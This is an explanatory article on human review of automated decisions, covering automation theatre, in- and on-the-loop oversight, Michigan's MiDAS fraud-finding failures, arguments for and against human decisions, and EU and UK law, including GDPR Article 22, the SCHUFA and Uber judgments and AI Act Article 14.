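# Human review in automated decision systems: when a person must decide, and when review is only for show

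## What are a human review boundary and automation theatre?

Governments, banks, insurers and employers use software to settle questions that their staff once settled by hand, such as who receives a benefit, which applicant gets an interview, or whether a payment goes through. An automated decision system is software whose output settles or strongly shapes a decision about a person, a payment or a record. It need not involve artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, takes the same broad view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which covers both software that follows fixed rules and software that learns from data.

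Automated decision systems make mistakes, and organisations usually respond by putting a person in the process. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, and warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence for a person's judgement. A review step looks the same on an organisation chart whether the reviewer is thinking or only clicking, so it helps to have separate words for the two.

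A human review boundary is the point in a process where a decision must wait until a person with the power to change it has considered it. Review after the decision letter has gone out does not meet this definition, nor does review by someone who can only forward the case.

Automation theatre is a process that an organisation presents as human decision-making although the system decides and the person only confirms. The phrase has no settled definition, and it could just as easily mean the reverse, a show of automation with people hidden behind it. Writers on the problem also use other terms. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of human control while the real control weakens. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" with "substantive"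 review. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* (2026), a personal blog post, uses "human override theater" for employment decisions and describes it as using an approval step to make a decision look controlled. That wording suggests a purpose, which "fictional human oversight" does not. It seems better to leave purpose out of the definition, because managers may sincerely believe that their reviewers are deciding, and their sincerity does not help the person affected by the decision.

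### From score to execution

In an invented example, a benefits agency runs software every night that compares the benefits claimants received with the earnings employers reported. When the two do not match, the software scores how likely an overpayment is. Above a certain score, it also drafts a recovery notice with a sum and a repayment schedule. Five reviewers share a queue that receives 2,000 of these drafts a day. A reviewer who opens a case sees the claimant's name, the score, the sum and the draft; the claimant's full file is a few screens away. The reviewer can approve the notice, change it or reject it, and no notice goes out without an approval. After approval, the agency posts the notice and its payment system starts deducting the money from the claimant's future benefits. Every notice ends with the line "A member of our staff has reviewed this decision."

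The score is only an estimate about a case. A recommendation proposes an act based on that estimate, here a notice for a particular sum. The decision commits the agency to that act. In execution, the agency sends the letter and the deductions begin.

These are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper, because much of the deciding happens before the stage called the decision. By the time a recommendation appears on a screen, the software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them, as the EDPS points out. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. An earlier step can also count as a decision in law. As Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the EU's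 highest court has held, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

A boundary can be placed at several points in this process. The agency could put a person between the score and the recommendation to choose which mismatches deserve a notice. Its actual design puts the reviewers between the recommendation and the decision. It could also ask a manager to release each day's batch to the post room, between the decision and its execution, though the manager could stop a batch without having considered any single case in it. No boundary can be placed after execution. Human intervention, the review that someone can ask for after receiving an automated decision, may repair the damage, but it happens after the decision has been carried out.

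A person's position in the process determines what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), lists points where a person might be involved, from setting the goal through confirming a transaction to investigating an incident, and notes that each gives the person different information and a different workload. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it. At the agency, an official who approves the rule "send a notice above this score" will never learn that one employer reported the same month's wages twice. The survey classes a request for approval as notification rather than control if the system makes it only after doing something irreversible.

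### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on the subject describes a person's role in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when no decision takes effect until that person acts on it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person monitors it and can step in. Baum and Laux note that this vocabulary has an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, and that "human in the loop" now covers very different arrangements. Their examples are someone who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

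Baum and Laux propose distinguishing "in the loop" from "on the loop" by cause and effect instead of by spatial metaphor. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no effective decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, modify or override the result. They place the dividing line between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. This is only one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but it reverses what happens when the human doesn't respond. If all five reviewers at the agency fell ill on the same day, 2,000 notices would go out under a veto window and none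 under an approval gate.

This distinction doesn't depend on how long the review takes. If the agency holds its notices for a week and a person can stop any of them in that time, they can affect the individual case. A monthly audit of notices already posted can change only later notices.

"Over the loop" has no equally clear definition. According to *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of the country's 2019 framework, the person over the loop can adjust parameters and keeps partial control. Singapore's data protection commission, the PDPC, clarified the phrase in the framework's second edition in 2020 by explaining the person's supervisory role. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank chose this approach for its anti-money-laundering model to give the model freedom in deciding about transactions. On most of these readings, the person over the loop at the agency would be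 the manager who sets the score threshold and reads the monthly figures. That manager never considers an individual claimant, but may have more influence over claimants than all five reviewers together.

A human review boundary therefore needs a gate, but a gate is not enough. Under Baum and Laux's definition, a person whose sign-off is mandatory is a human in the loop, even if they approve every case without thought. They reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is ready and able to monitor operations consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the system's risks. A reviewer who approves each notice as it comes up, with no training in how the matching goes wrong and no view of the pattern across cases, is a human in the loop but not an overseer.

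They go further and define oversight as work done from outside the decision process, so being a required step in that process does not by itself make someone an overseer. This is partly a choice about words, and they accept that one person can hold both roles. But they warn that combining the roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Their more useful conclusion, which does not depend on the definition, is that a well-prepared person who can stop the system may protect people better than a bored one who must approve each decision.

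### Actual and apparent involvement

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) adds a distinction that these terms don't cover, between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be to outsiders. It also has a stricter test than Baum and Laux's for being in the loop. A machine does the first sorting of cases, and the human must have some meaningful influence over what happens in particular cases. A reviewer who confirms everything without thinking is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test but not by this one, so two careful people can disagree about whether the same office has a human in the loop.

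| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | Manifest humanity: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of imaging software | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk reads out a refusal and has no authority to change it |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | Faux automation: remote workers steer a delivery robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery allocates a benefit or a burden |

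"Skeuomorphic" comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that remains as ornament after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. A person in an automated system can be ornamental in the same way. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who turns a driver away because the insurance card is digital and the rules require paper. The driver argues because there is a person to argue with, but the clerk cannot override anything.

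Faux automation misleads in the other direction. The Kiwibot, a food delivery robot on trial in Berkeley in 2019, took directions every five to ten seconds from workers in Colombia. Expensify, an expenses app, sent receipts to human transcribers while users believed a machine was reading them. Amazon's "Just Walk Out" checkout used 1,000 reviewers in India, according to Gizmodo's *10 Modern 'Mechanical Turks'*. Google's Duplex, which telephones businesses to make bookings, misled people in both directions. In its first demonstrations, it did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later admitted that a human had started about a quarter of the calls and had stepped into about 15 per cent of the rest.

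Either mismatch makes a decision harder to contest. People who face skeuomorphic humanity direct their effort at someone who cannot help them, while people who face fake automation blame software for what a person did. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also see a harm to the public, because citizens cannot argue about whether to automate a kind of decision if they believe officials are still making it.

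Automation theatre is only one of the cases in the skeuomorphic cell, which also includes chatbots that pass for people and care robots with a human manner, where there is no reviewer. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think some of these illusions may be worth keeping, for instance when an elderly patient is happier with a machine that feels human. That defence seems hard to extend to a recovery notice, because the recipient needs to know whether there is anyone to persuade. In that case, an organisation can fix the mismatch by giving the reviewer real power or by using declared automation, which means saying openly that the system decides and providing the safeguards that this requires, such as notice, explanation and appeal.

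The grid is a simplification, as its inventors acknowledge, because both involvement and appearance come in degrees. A reviewer at the agency might consider the few unusual cases carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny, so one morning's work would fall into two cells.

### Quasi-automation and humanwashing

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automated in every respect except that it includes a human as a rubber stamp. He examines the human's role in three cases. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to do it adequately, which is too long for most emergencies. Police officers who receive a computer-generated lead on an air passenger can in theory ignore it, but in practice they carry out the search, partly because each search also tests the system's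 hypothesis. Wagner bases this account partly on conversations with people who know the work. Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each item, and software chose which complaints reached them.

The three cases differ in what the human does. The officer and the moderator act on what the system sends them, but the driver approves nothing and is, in Baum and Laux's terms, on the loop, with a switch that is too slow to use. In all three, there is a human to blame when something goes wrong, which is the liability in Wagner's title. In the police example, the officer is personally liable, while no framework holds the software's developers liable. The organisation may also benefit because the special rules for automated decisions can stop applying once a person takes part. UK law now limits this by treating a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase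 that the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* quotes from the statute.

Wagner gives seven signs for telling quasi-automation from real review. Review is more likely to be quasi-automation if the reviewer has little time, weak qualifications or poor support for stressful work, or has to adapt to the system. Heavy personal liability is another sign, because it suggests that the organisation wants someone to absorb the blame. For review to be real, the reviewer must also have all the relevant information, and must have the authority to change decisions and use it regularly. Regular use is the least reliable sign, because a reviewer who almost never disagrees may be rubber-stamping, or may be working with a system that is almost never wrong.

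The EDPS extends Wagner's term to human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations, which would cover nearly anyone who uses advice from a computer. Its narrower practical proposal is that, where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and protect people accordingly.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) models its title on "greenwashing" and applies the word to language that presents a system in the best possible light and leaves out the uncomfortable facts. Its main example is the phrase "human in the loop". In early engineering diagrams, readings flowed from a machine's sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back, forming a real loop. A decision about a benefit claim has no such return path. Everyday usage adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed,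 whereas a control loop exists to change what happens next. A listener can therefore think that a person has control when the speaker has promised only that the person will be informed.

Their objection to the ambiguity matters more than their objection to the geometry, since Baum and Laux define the phrase without any circle. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human takes part in training or in live decisions, then what effect the human has, and what evidence there is of that effect. If the human has no evident effect on live decisions, they suspect humanwashing.

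All these terms can apply to the benefits agency, but they don't always apply together. If the five reviewers approve every notice without opening a file, the process is quasi-automated, whether or not claimants know about the reviewers. It becomes automation theatre when the agency presents the result as a human decision, which the line at the foot of the notice implies it is. If the agency instead wrote "our software made this decision and a member of staff released it", the process would still be quasi-automated but would not be automation theatre. Humanwashing requires neither the reviewers nor the notices, since the company that sells the software could do it in a brochure before the agency had bought anything.

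## Which decisions need a person, and why?

An organisation that presents a system's decision as a person's is misleading people, but that does not mean a person should have made the decision. A reviewer adds nothing but delay to some decisions, while leaving the reviewer out of others can do serious damage, as happened when Michigan let software decide who had committed unemployment fraud.

### MiDAS

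Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began building the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011. The agency wanted the software to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

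MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and from state and federal bodies, and flagged discrepancies. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account without explaining why they were under suspicion. Certain answers, or a failure to answer, led to a finding of fraud. According to an earlier Sixth Circuit ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the system automatically found fraud if someone had reported no income for a week in a quarter when they did earn something. It also collected the money automatically by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages, according to the trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average.

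One claimant, whose story appeared in Northern Express, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned in each week. The numbers differed, so MiDAS recorded fraud. A person comparing the two sets of figures would probably have noticed that they added up to the same total. The claimant needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

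Accounts of MiDAS often quote an error rate of 93 per cent. That figure comes from a partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered at the time. The state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a fuller review of 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by software alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which the software had opened the case and passed it to an investigator. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) compares the 44 per cent with the 93 per cent from the earlier review, but the comparable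 figure is the 85 per cent from the same review.

The gap between the two reversal rates does not by itself measure the value of an investigator, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. If the referred cases were more suspicious, more of the findings would have held up whoever decided them. If they were harder, the investigators did better than the figures indicate. A reversal is also not quite the same as an error. The agency said that in most reversals, claimants had received money they had no right to but had not intended fraud.

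The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, of the cases with staff involvement reviewed so far, 47.5 per cent had been reversed. In 72 per cent of those reversals, the original finding relied on averaging a quarter's wages over its weeks to show that someone had worked while claiming, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Had those findings stood, the reversal rate would have been about 13 per cent. The investigators' record therefore looks much worse if they are held responsible for applying a rule they did not write. A person who checks each case against a bad rule will confirm the rule's mistakes.

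Michigan began refunding more than $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, the local broadcaster WKAR (2017) reported. A $20 million settlement came later, after claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). The agency had stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left them to trained staff, but in 2021 a claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called him every day with similar problems.

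### What each reason asks of the reviewer

After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud finding. Crootof and colleagues think such rules usually leave out the important part, what the person is supposed to do. They list nine roles a human in the loop can fill, and different roles need different powers.

A reviewer correcting errors needs the evidence behind the output and the power to change the result. In the Michigan fraud cases, reviewers needed the employer's weekly figures and a way to reach the claimant. Crootof and colleagues also class correcting bias as a corrective role, but it is a different job. It needs someone who can look across many cases, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot tell that the system goes wrong more often for one group than for another.

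Sometimes the output is correct by the rule and still wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assesses the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, a physician has to adjust the estimate. In philosophy and law, individual justice is the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it.

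An earlier paper by Binns, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), gives the clearest version of this reasoning. A model gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, so it treats each person as a member of a group that shares those features. Adding features only makes the groups smaller. Individual justice would allow kinds of information and reasoning that nobody had listed in advance. This argument is strongest against systems that take a fixed set of inputs. It is less clear how far it applies to software that can read a claimant's letter, though such software can still only use the information it receives.

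The reviewer here needs discretion, meaning authority to depart from the rule, which an error-checker does not need and perhaps should not have. Binns takes seriously the risk that a reviewer who makes an exception for one claimant will be unfair to another who looks the same on paper. Aristotle held that judges should treat like cases alike, but also that some matters do not fit general rules. If software chooses which cases reach a person, only the claimants in those cases have a chance of individual justice. Binns (2019) also warned, in slides for the talk *Explaining algorithms and automation*, that "upstream automation may fetter downstream discretion".

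It is harder to specify what a reviewer must do to respect the person affected. On the strong view, a human decision is respectful because a human makes it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, defends a version of this view, arguing that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply, which software cannot be. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker view may be easier to accept, on which the human matters because of what they do, such as hearing the claimant's side. That takes time and an understanding of the reasons for the decision. They add that someone whose role is only to justify a decision needs insight into it but no power to change it. Such a person may help by explaining a refusal, but this does not amount to human review, and a claimant who mistakes the explanation for a hearing is still dealing with someone who cannot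 change the decision.

A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without these, Crootof and colleagues warn, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. Neither helmsman had realised that the wrong station was steering, because the new navigation system displayed the notice in such small type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the system to its destroyers.

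Michigan had the opposite problem, since there was no reviewer to blame. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that in 2023 a split Sixth Circuit panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury. Having a caseworker sign every notice would not have made it easier to hold the people who chose the wage rule accountable.

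Reviewers need the least judgement when their role is to slow a process down. Crootof and colleagues call this a friction role, in which people are useful because they are slow, and give the example of a regulator who makes human traders approve each high-frequency trade. The role requires only a pause and the power to refuse. A fixed waiting period before an agency garnishes wages would serve part of the same purpose without a reviewer. Crootof and colleagues distinguish friction from resilience, the role of someone who can stop the whole system when it malfunctions. In Michigan, that person would have needed the monthly totals more than any claimant's file, because only the totals would have clearly shown a fivefold rise in fraud findings.

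The remaining roles include showing that somebody has done something about automation, preserving a job, and helping people use the system. These may be worth paying for, but they are weak reasons to delay a decision.

### The case for leaving people out

People also decide inconsistently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who choose after a hearing between releasing someone on a personal bond and requiring cash bail. Across similar cases, the same magistrate reached similar outcomes 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The researchers estimate that one pair of magistrates disagrees in 94 per cent of cases where the defendant is 24 or younger.

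The study also found that a short decision tree could reproduce at least 85 per cent of the rulings of 17 magistrates, excluding the rulings that no good model explained. This is less striking than it sounds, because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, and a rule of always refusing would match about that share.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no justification for a general right to a human decision. He argues that when a person and a learning system can both do a task, the system will often make fewer errors overall. He also doubts that a hearing before a person is more dignified. In a mass system of welfare or criminal cases, an official may rank someone in minutes, take a dislike to them and air their failings in public. An official's reasoning can be as opaque as a model. Software also has reasons behind it, since its designers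 chose its data and goals, and officials cannot rewrite those reasons afterwards as easily as their own. Huq would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. The case against human review seems strongest for fixed rules. If a grant goes to every household below a set income, the decision is arithmetic, and an official's judgement can only add favouritism or mistakes. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, notes that reviewers may bring their own biases or lack the competence for the job, so adding them can make matters worse.

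The bail study also found that no good model explained some of each magistrate's rulings, from 2 to 33 per cent depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings. Every one traced back to a mistake in the data, to charges from outside the county that the database lacked, or to some detail of the case that came up at the hearing. An organisation would want a person to decide cases like these. Manchanda and colleagues say that people are always needed for recourse, partly because errors in criminal justice data are common. Missing facts may also account for some of the inconsistency, because two cases can look alike in a database and differ in the hearing room. But they do not easily explain why each magistrate's rulings are so much more consistent with his or her own than with other magistrates'.

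Inconsistency does have one advantage. A harsh magistrate harms the defendants who come before that magistrate, while a fault in shared software reaches everyone.

Huq's own argument is also weaker for fraud findings than for bail, because he distinguishes predictions from findings about past conduct. He uses the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Only the friend's evidence depends on the screen's actual colour. Huq thinks evidence like the owner's is good enough for a prediction, but he sees a problem with using it to hold someone responsible for a past act. Averaged wages are like the owner's evidence, because a quarter's average is the same whether or not the claimant worked in the week in question.

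He does not think this justifies a right to a human decision. He argues that the loss falls mainly on the state, because its penalties deter less when they do not match what people did, and that a machine could also work from individual evidence. Both points seem right, but they leave out that somebody has to obtain that evidence. In 15 per cent of the reversals in Michigan's interim count, the agency got new facts by contacting the claimant.

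Huq also observes that people take part in every automated decision at some stage, at least as designers, so the dispute is over when they take part. Average accuracy cannot settle this, because a system that is more accurate than officials overall can still garnish the wrong person's wages, and that person needs someone who can correct the mistake in time.

### Where to place the boundary

Five properties of a decision help determine whether a person should consider it before it takes effect. The first is severity, which is how much someone could lose if the decision is wrong. The second is reversibility, which is whether the organisation can restore what they lost, and how soon. For example, a refund paid several years later returns the money but doesn't make up for what they went without in the meantime.

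The wording of a rule often shows when a decision needs discretion. Words such as "intended", "reasonable" or "good cause" call for judgement that cannot be made from a wage record alone. If the rule uses only recorded facts and a formula, a reviewer can do little more than check the arithmetic.

When one fault could affect many people, a different kind of reviewer is needed. If a faulty rule produces 2,000 bad notices, five reviewers who each see one notice may approve all five. Someone needs to examine the rule before launch, then check the totals and a sample of cases afterward.

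The easier a decision is to appeal, the more human review an organisation can safely leave until afterwards. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud held up in only 8 per cent of appeals against MiDAS findings, which suggests that appeals worked well for the people who made them. But by the agency's figures, appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, while nobody appealed in 62,784, and the agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the unappealed cases. The state auditor found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014, so accused people could not appeal in time. Some may also have struggled to work out what they were answering, since a lawyer told Michigan Public that MiDAS could send one claimant five or six notices, followed by a separate fraud notice for each.

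These properties cannot be combined into a single score. A severe decision that is hard to undo needs a person involved before it takes effect, even if the rule leaves little room for judgement. When a decision is mild but calls for discretion, human involvement can often wait until someone appeals, provided that people can appeal in practice. Some statutes require a person for certain decisions, regardless of the organisation's own assessment.

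The hypothetical benefits agency could apply the criteria to three decisions: finding that a claimant committed fraud, paying a claimant $30 because it used last year's rate by mistake, and marking a claimant as dead after a match with another register.

| | Fraud finding | $30 payment | Marking as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | High: a debt, a penalty and an accusation | Low | High: every payment stops |
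| **Reversibility** | Slow and partial | Easy | Easy in the agency's own file, hard once other bodies copy it |
| **Need for discretion** | High: fraud requires intent | None | Low, but the match may be wrong |
| **People hit by one fault** | Thousands, if the rule is bad | Everyone on the old rate | Few, or many if the register is faulty |
| **Ease of appeal** | Poor, if notices go unread | Good | Poor: the claimant may learn of it only when the money stops |
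| **Person beforehand?** | Yes, for each case | No, only for the new rate and the total | Yes, for each case |

The reviewer of a fraud finding needs both sets of wage records, the claimant's account, and the authority to conclude that the claimant was overpaid but did not commit fraud. The death record requires almost no judgment, so a clerk can settle most cases by telephoning the claimant. The agency might also write to the claimant and wait a few weeks before making the change, though this protects only people who open the letter.

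The $30 payment needs no prior review. The rule is fixed, a mistake costs the claimant nothing at the time, and a queue would only delay money that the agency already owes. One fault could still affect every claimant on the old rate, so an official should approve the new rate, and the run should stop if the total exceeds a set limit. Recovering any overpayment later is a separate decision, and the severity of a mistake would be different.

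## What do EU and UK law require?

European data protection law applies special rules to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, rather than weighing severity, reversibility and ease of appeal for each kind of decision, as the benefits agency did with its three. These rules don't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so judges and regulators have had to work out what counts as a real part.

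### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

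In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the paragraph is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break without anyone complaining. The court rejected the reading, suggested by the word "right", that an organisation does nothing wrong until somebody objects.

Article 22(2) has three exceptions. The first covers decisions necessary for a contract between the organisation and the person. The EU's data protection regulators, in their joint guidelines on Article 22 (2018), read "necessary" narrowly, so the exception fails if the organisation could reach the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. They say an employer may qualify if it receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and cannot practically sift them by hand. The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, as long as that law also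 protects the person's interests. The third covers decisions based on the person's explicit consent.

A public body such as the benefits agency would usually need a law authorising the automated decision. It has no contract with its claimants, and the GDPR's preamble treats consent to a public authority as unlikely to be freely given.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards of its own. The fourth paragraph adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organisation can base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, and it needs safeguards in both cases.

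Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The 2018 guidelines state that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", although a literal reading of "solely" would let it do so by having someone press a button. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect an organisation to record how far people are involved, and at what stage, when it assesses the system's risks to data protection.

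The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject), and they do not bind the courts. An organisation can therefore be wrong about whether its human review meets the legal standard, and may not find out until a judge examines its process.

### When a score is the decision

*SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the case in which the Court of Justice settled that Article 22 is a prohibition, concerned a step before human review. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation and received the score and an outline of the method, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had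 made the decision.

The court disagreed in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

The court was largely concerned that the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it would not have to explain because it would not have made a decision.

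The judgment leaves open how much reliance is "strong". A bank that nearly always follows the score clearly relies on it strongly, while one that often lends to people with poor scores probably does not. National courts must decide the cases in between. The consequences for software suppliers could still be large. By the same reasoning, a company that ranks job applicants for employers may be making the decision itself if the employers hardly look below the top of the list. It would then need one of the three exceptions, which may be hard to meet because the applicants have no contract with it.

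The benefits agency produces its own scores, so this gap does not arise. The agency is responsible for both the score and the notice, and the important question is still whether its reviewers have any influence on the outcome after the score is produced and before the notice is sent.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court had to decide what the quoted phrase means.

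The court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, concisely and in a form she can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. At the benefits agency, an explanation of this kind, which a claimant can check against a payslip, might read: "We would not have sent this notice if your employer had reported these wages in April instead of March."

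If an agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. National law cannot automatically rule out disclosure whenever a trade secret is involved.

The court tied this explanation to the safeguards in Article 22, because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand. But only people who have received an automated decision are entitled to the explanation. A company that persuades everyone that its staff make the decisions therefore avoids both the duty to explain and Article 22's prohibition.

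### The Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that kind of claim in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers, most of them in the UK, after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company maintained that people had made these decisions. It said that staff on a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated each alert, and that two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The Amsterdam district court had accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

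The appeal court concluded that Uber had not shown human intervention that was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the Kraków staff had or how much they knew, and nobody had heard the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

The judgment matters for other organisations for two reasons. First, Uber lost because it had to show that its staff had done more than click through the alerts, and it lacked the evidence. The court did not have to find that they had only clicked through. Second, a second signature helped little. Two reviewers who see the same alert and the same limited file may agree because neither can see what is wrong. A conversation with the driver could have brought in facts that the software did not have. The Dutch data protection authority has since published a tool for designing human review.

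### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires human oversight, but it regulates the product rather than the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers. Under Article 14 of the Act, a company that develops a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. If the benefits agency's software counts as AI, its recovery notices would fall within the last group.

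The design must enable the people overseeing the system to understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular case, and to stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

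Article 22 concerns whether a person took a real part in a particular decision, while Article 14 concerns whether people could oversee the system if they tried. A developer might satisfy Article 14 with a screen that shows the evidence, a working override button and instructions that disclose the system's weaknesses. If the agency using the system then gives its reviewers a minute per case, the decisions may still be solely automated under Article 22, and the agency will be at fault.

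Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, but Article 22 can still apply to its decisions. MiDAS might have been such a system if Michigan had been in the EU, because it used a fixed rule about income in a quarter.

Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve individual outputs. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch may be enough where the risks allow it. The exception, and the closest the Act comes to a human review boundary, is its rule for software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

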